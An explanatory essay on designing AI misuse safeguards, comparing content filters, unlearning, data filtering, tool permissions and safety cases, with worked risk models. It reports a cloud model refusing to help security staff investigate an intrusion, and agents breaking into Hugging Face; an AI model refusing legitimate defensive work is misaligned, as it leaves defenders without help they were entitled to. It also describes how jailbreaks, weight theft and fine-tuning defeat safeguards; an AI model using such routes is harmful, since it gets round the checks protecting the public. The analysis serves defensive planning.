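Filters and refusal training are likely to fail together, since the same disguised request can get past both. Unlearning and tool permissions don't depend on recognising harm, so they have different weaknesses.

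Safeguards that fail separately against one kind of attacker can fail together against another. Someone who steals the weights escapes the filter, the identity checks and the tool permissions at once. Only limits built into the weights would remain, and the thief could try to remove them by fine-tuning. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unguarded biology capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

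### From test results to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. In an inability case, developers argue that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm. In a control case, they assume the model has that capability and argue that safeguards keep attackers from using it. If testing with the filter off reveals no such capability, the result supports an inability case, which doesn't depend on the filter.

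If the filter-off test finds a dangerous capability, the developer needs a control case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes one for a hypothetical developer worried about novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests they get answered, grading each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). The red team attacks most of the safeguards together, so the result includes any tendency for them to fail together. The developer measures account bans separately and adds the delay each ban would have caused.

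The next step turns this time into risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. Safeguards act on p(t). If an attacker needs r requests, would take r/Q days to make them with an unguarded model, and must spend E(r) extra days evading safeguards, then

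p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

In other words, the attacker gets the same help but later, and some will give up first.

Suppose 100 novices make an attempt each year, half of them willing to spend 30 days and the other half 90 days. Suppose also that evading the safeguards takes two thirds of their time. Someone who spends 90 days with the guarded model then gets only as far as they would in 30 days with the unguarded one.

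| Situation | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| Unguarded assistant | 1% | 4% | 2.5 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6 |

The guarded assistant adds 0.3 successes a year to the existing risk, and the unguarded one would add 2.2. If the developer had decided in advance to tolerate at most 1 extra success a year, it could release the guarded version.

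Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the limit because novices need a long time to complete a project. A developer that can repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month therefore stays below the limit.

A capability limit would lower the chance of success with the unguarded model. In the example above, suppose unlearning reduced successes with the unguarded model from 2.5 to 1.2 a year. The assistant would then add 0.9 a year even if every other safeguard failed permanently, which is below the developer's limit of 1. The developer would still want to repair the filter, but its safety case would no longer depend on repairing it in time.

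The numbers in such a model are very uncertain, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. Experts have to guess how many people will make an attempt and how long they will persist. The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. The method also works poorly when a few answers are enough to do great harm, since there may be no time to respond. The method may be most useful for making developers state their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

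### The designs compared

The table applies the same questions to the main designs.

| Design | Holds when the filter misses? | Survives fine-tuning? | Legitimate use lost | Reversible? | Suits open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter content filter | No | Usually, if the filter is separate and the company runs it | Harmless requests it flags | Yes, quickly | No, users can remove it |
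| Filtered training data | Yes, unless the user supplies the knowledge | Longer than most methods | The whole subject, for everyone | Slowly, by further training | Yes, the best option so far |
| Unlearning | Partly | Usually not | The subject and some related knowledge | Yes, if the company keeps the original | Weakly |
| Removable modules | Yes, in small models | Fairly well, if deleted | The subject, for unapproved users | Yes, for a company that keeps them | Yes, if deleted before release |
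| Weaker public model | Yes | Mostly, though training can add skills | The stronger model, on every subject | Yes, quickly | Yes |
| Milder answers | Partly, unless a jailbreak overrides them | No | Detail on dual-use questions | By retraining | Weakly |
| Narrow tool permissions | Yes for actions, no for text | Yes | Tasks that need the missing tools | Yes, quickly | No, users choose their own tools |
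| Fast response | Only after someone notices | Not for copies outside the company | Some privacy, and temporary loss of service | Yes | No, copies can't be recalled |

For a hosted agent, narrow tool permissions do well on every question, so they are a good place to start. For dangerous text, the designs that best limit harm after a bypass also restrict legitimate users the most. Vetted access eases these restrictions for people who can get it.

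Being able to undo a restriction matters most when the danger is likely to change. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 do some vulnerability searches that Fable 5's filter would have blocked. A model trained without the relevant knowledge would have needed more training to do those searches.

### Objections to planning for failure

Graceful degradation can seem complacent when a bypass could lead to a pandemic that kills millions of people. Halving the deaths would not make that outcome acceptable, so perhaps developers should put all their effort into preventing bypasses.

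A limit can also reduce the chance that a bypass leads to any catastrophe. A weapons project has many steps, and a model that can't help with a difficult one may leave the attacker stuck. But this depends on which step the limit affects. Removing half of a model's relevant knowledge could achieve nothing if the attacker can find that half in a library. For harms of this kind, a developer should aim to remove enough capability that a bypassed model gives no serious help. If the developer can't do that, and attackers would need only a few answers, the case for keeping the capability away from the general public is strong, however good the filter is.

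Planning for failure might also give developers an excuse for a weak filter. A company could point to its unlearning and its response team, then save money on the filter. The risk is real because the benefits of a limit are harder to verify than a filter's failures. Developers can reduce it by setting a minimum standard for the filter that applies regardless of the other limits. For example, Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and outsiders can test that claim whatever else the company does. Developers could just as easily use their confidence in a good filter as an excuse not to limit anything else.

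A more immediate complaint from defenders and researchers is that restrictions hinder their work while attackers ignore them. Bianco (2026) gives an example in *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's main cloud model refused to help investigate the attack. Staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which delayed their response. Bianco points out that most organisations don't have the expertise to switch so quickly. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback that won't refuse.

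That case involved refusals, which an approved account might have avoided. A capability limit could be worse for defenders, because a model without the skill can't help even someone with permission. The limit also affects every request on the subject. If a security team makes 1,000 requests a week, a filter that wrongly blocks 5% of them affects 50, while unlearning may produce worse answers to all 1,000. In an emergency, though, a slightly worse answer may do much less harm than a refusal.

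The best reply is to offer approved users a version without the limit, as removable modules would allow. This still leaves out small organisations and independent researchers, who may find it hard to prove who they are. Developers should count this as a drawback of always-on limits when choosing a design.

Finally, restricting one model achieves less if attackers can use another. Bianco argues that attackers often don't need a jailbreak, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

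Delaying attackers by even a few months gives defenders time to repair flaws, and each new frontier model renews the delay because it starts ahead of the open models. Developers should review cyber restrictions every few months and lift those that no longer keep anything from attackers, so easily reversible limits are better suited to hacking. Permanent limits make more sense for knowledge that will stay dangerous and that other developers also withhold.

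### Choosing between a stricter filter and a capability limit

Suppose a company hosts a biology assistant and can afford one improvement. It expects 20 serious attackers a year. Each has a 10% chance of getting past the current filter over repeated attempts, and each success causes 5,000 units of harm on average. The expected harm is 20 × 10% × 5,000 = 10,000 units a year.

A stricter filter would lower each attacker's chance of success to 2%. It would also block 20,000 more harmless requests a year, a loss of 0.1 units each. A capability limit would leave the chance of success at 10% but reduce the harm from each success by 90%, to 500 units. It would make the answers to 500,000 legitimate requests slightly worse, a loss of 0.01 units each.

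| Design | Expected harm from attackers | Added cost to legitimate users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Stricter filter | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Capability limit | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Both | 200 | 7,000 | 7,200 |

These figures assume that the filter keeps working. On that assumption, the stricter filter is the best choice, and combining it with the capability limit is worse than using either alone. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works all year, all 20 attackers get through, and the total rises to 102,000 with the stricter filter and to 15,000 with the capability limit.

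Let u be the chance that this happens in a given year. The expected totals are

stricter filter: 4,000 + 98,000u

capability limit: 6,000 + 9,000u

The two designs are equal when u, the probability of a year-long universal jailbreak, is 2,000 / 89,000, or about 2.2%. The company should choose the stricter filter if it thinks the probability is lower than that, and the capability limit if it thinks the probability is higher.

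If the company can always repair the filter within a month, and attackers are spread evenly over the year, a universal jailbreak does only about a twelfth as much additional harm. The capability limit is then the better choice only if u is above about 27%. But a repair that takes a month is far too slow to stop an attacker who is waiting for a jailbreak and needs it for just one day, so the lower threshold is more accurate for that attacker.

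The choice also depends on whether the capability limit works as well as the company believes. If tests with the filter off showed that the limit reduced the harm by only half, the break-even point without fast repair would rise from 2.2% to about 11%. If fine-tuning or a few pasted documents could undo the limit entirely, the company would be giving up 5,000 units a year for no benefit.
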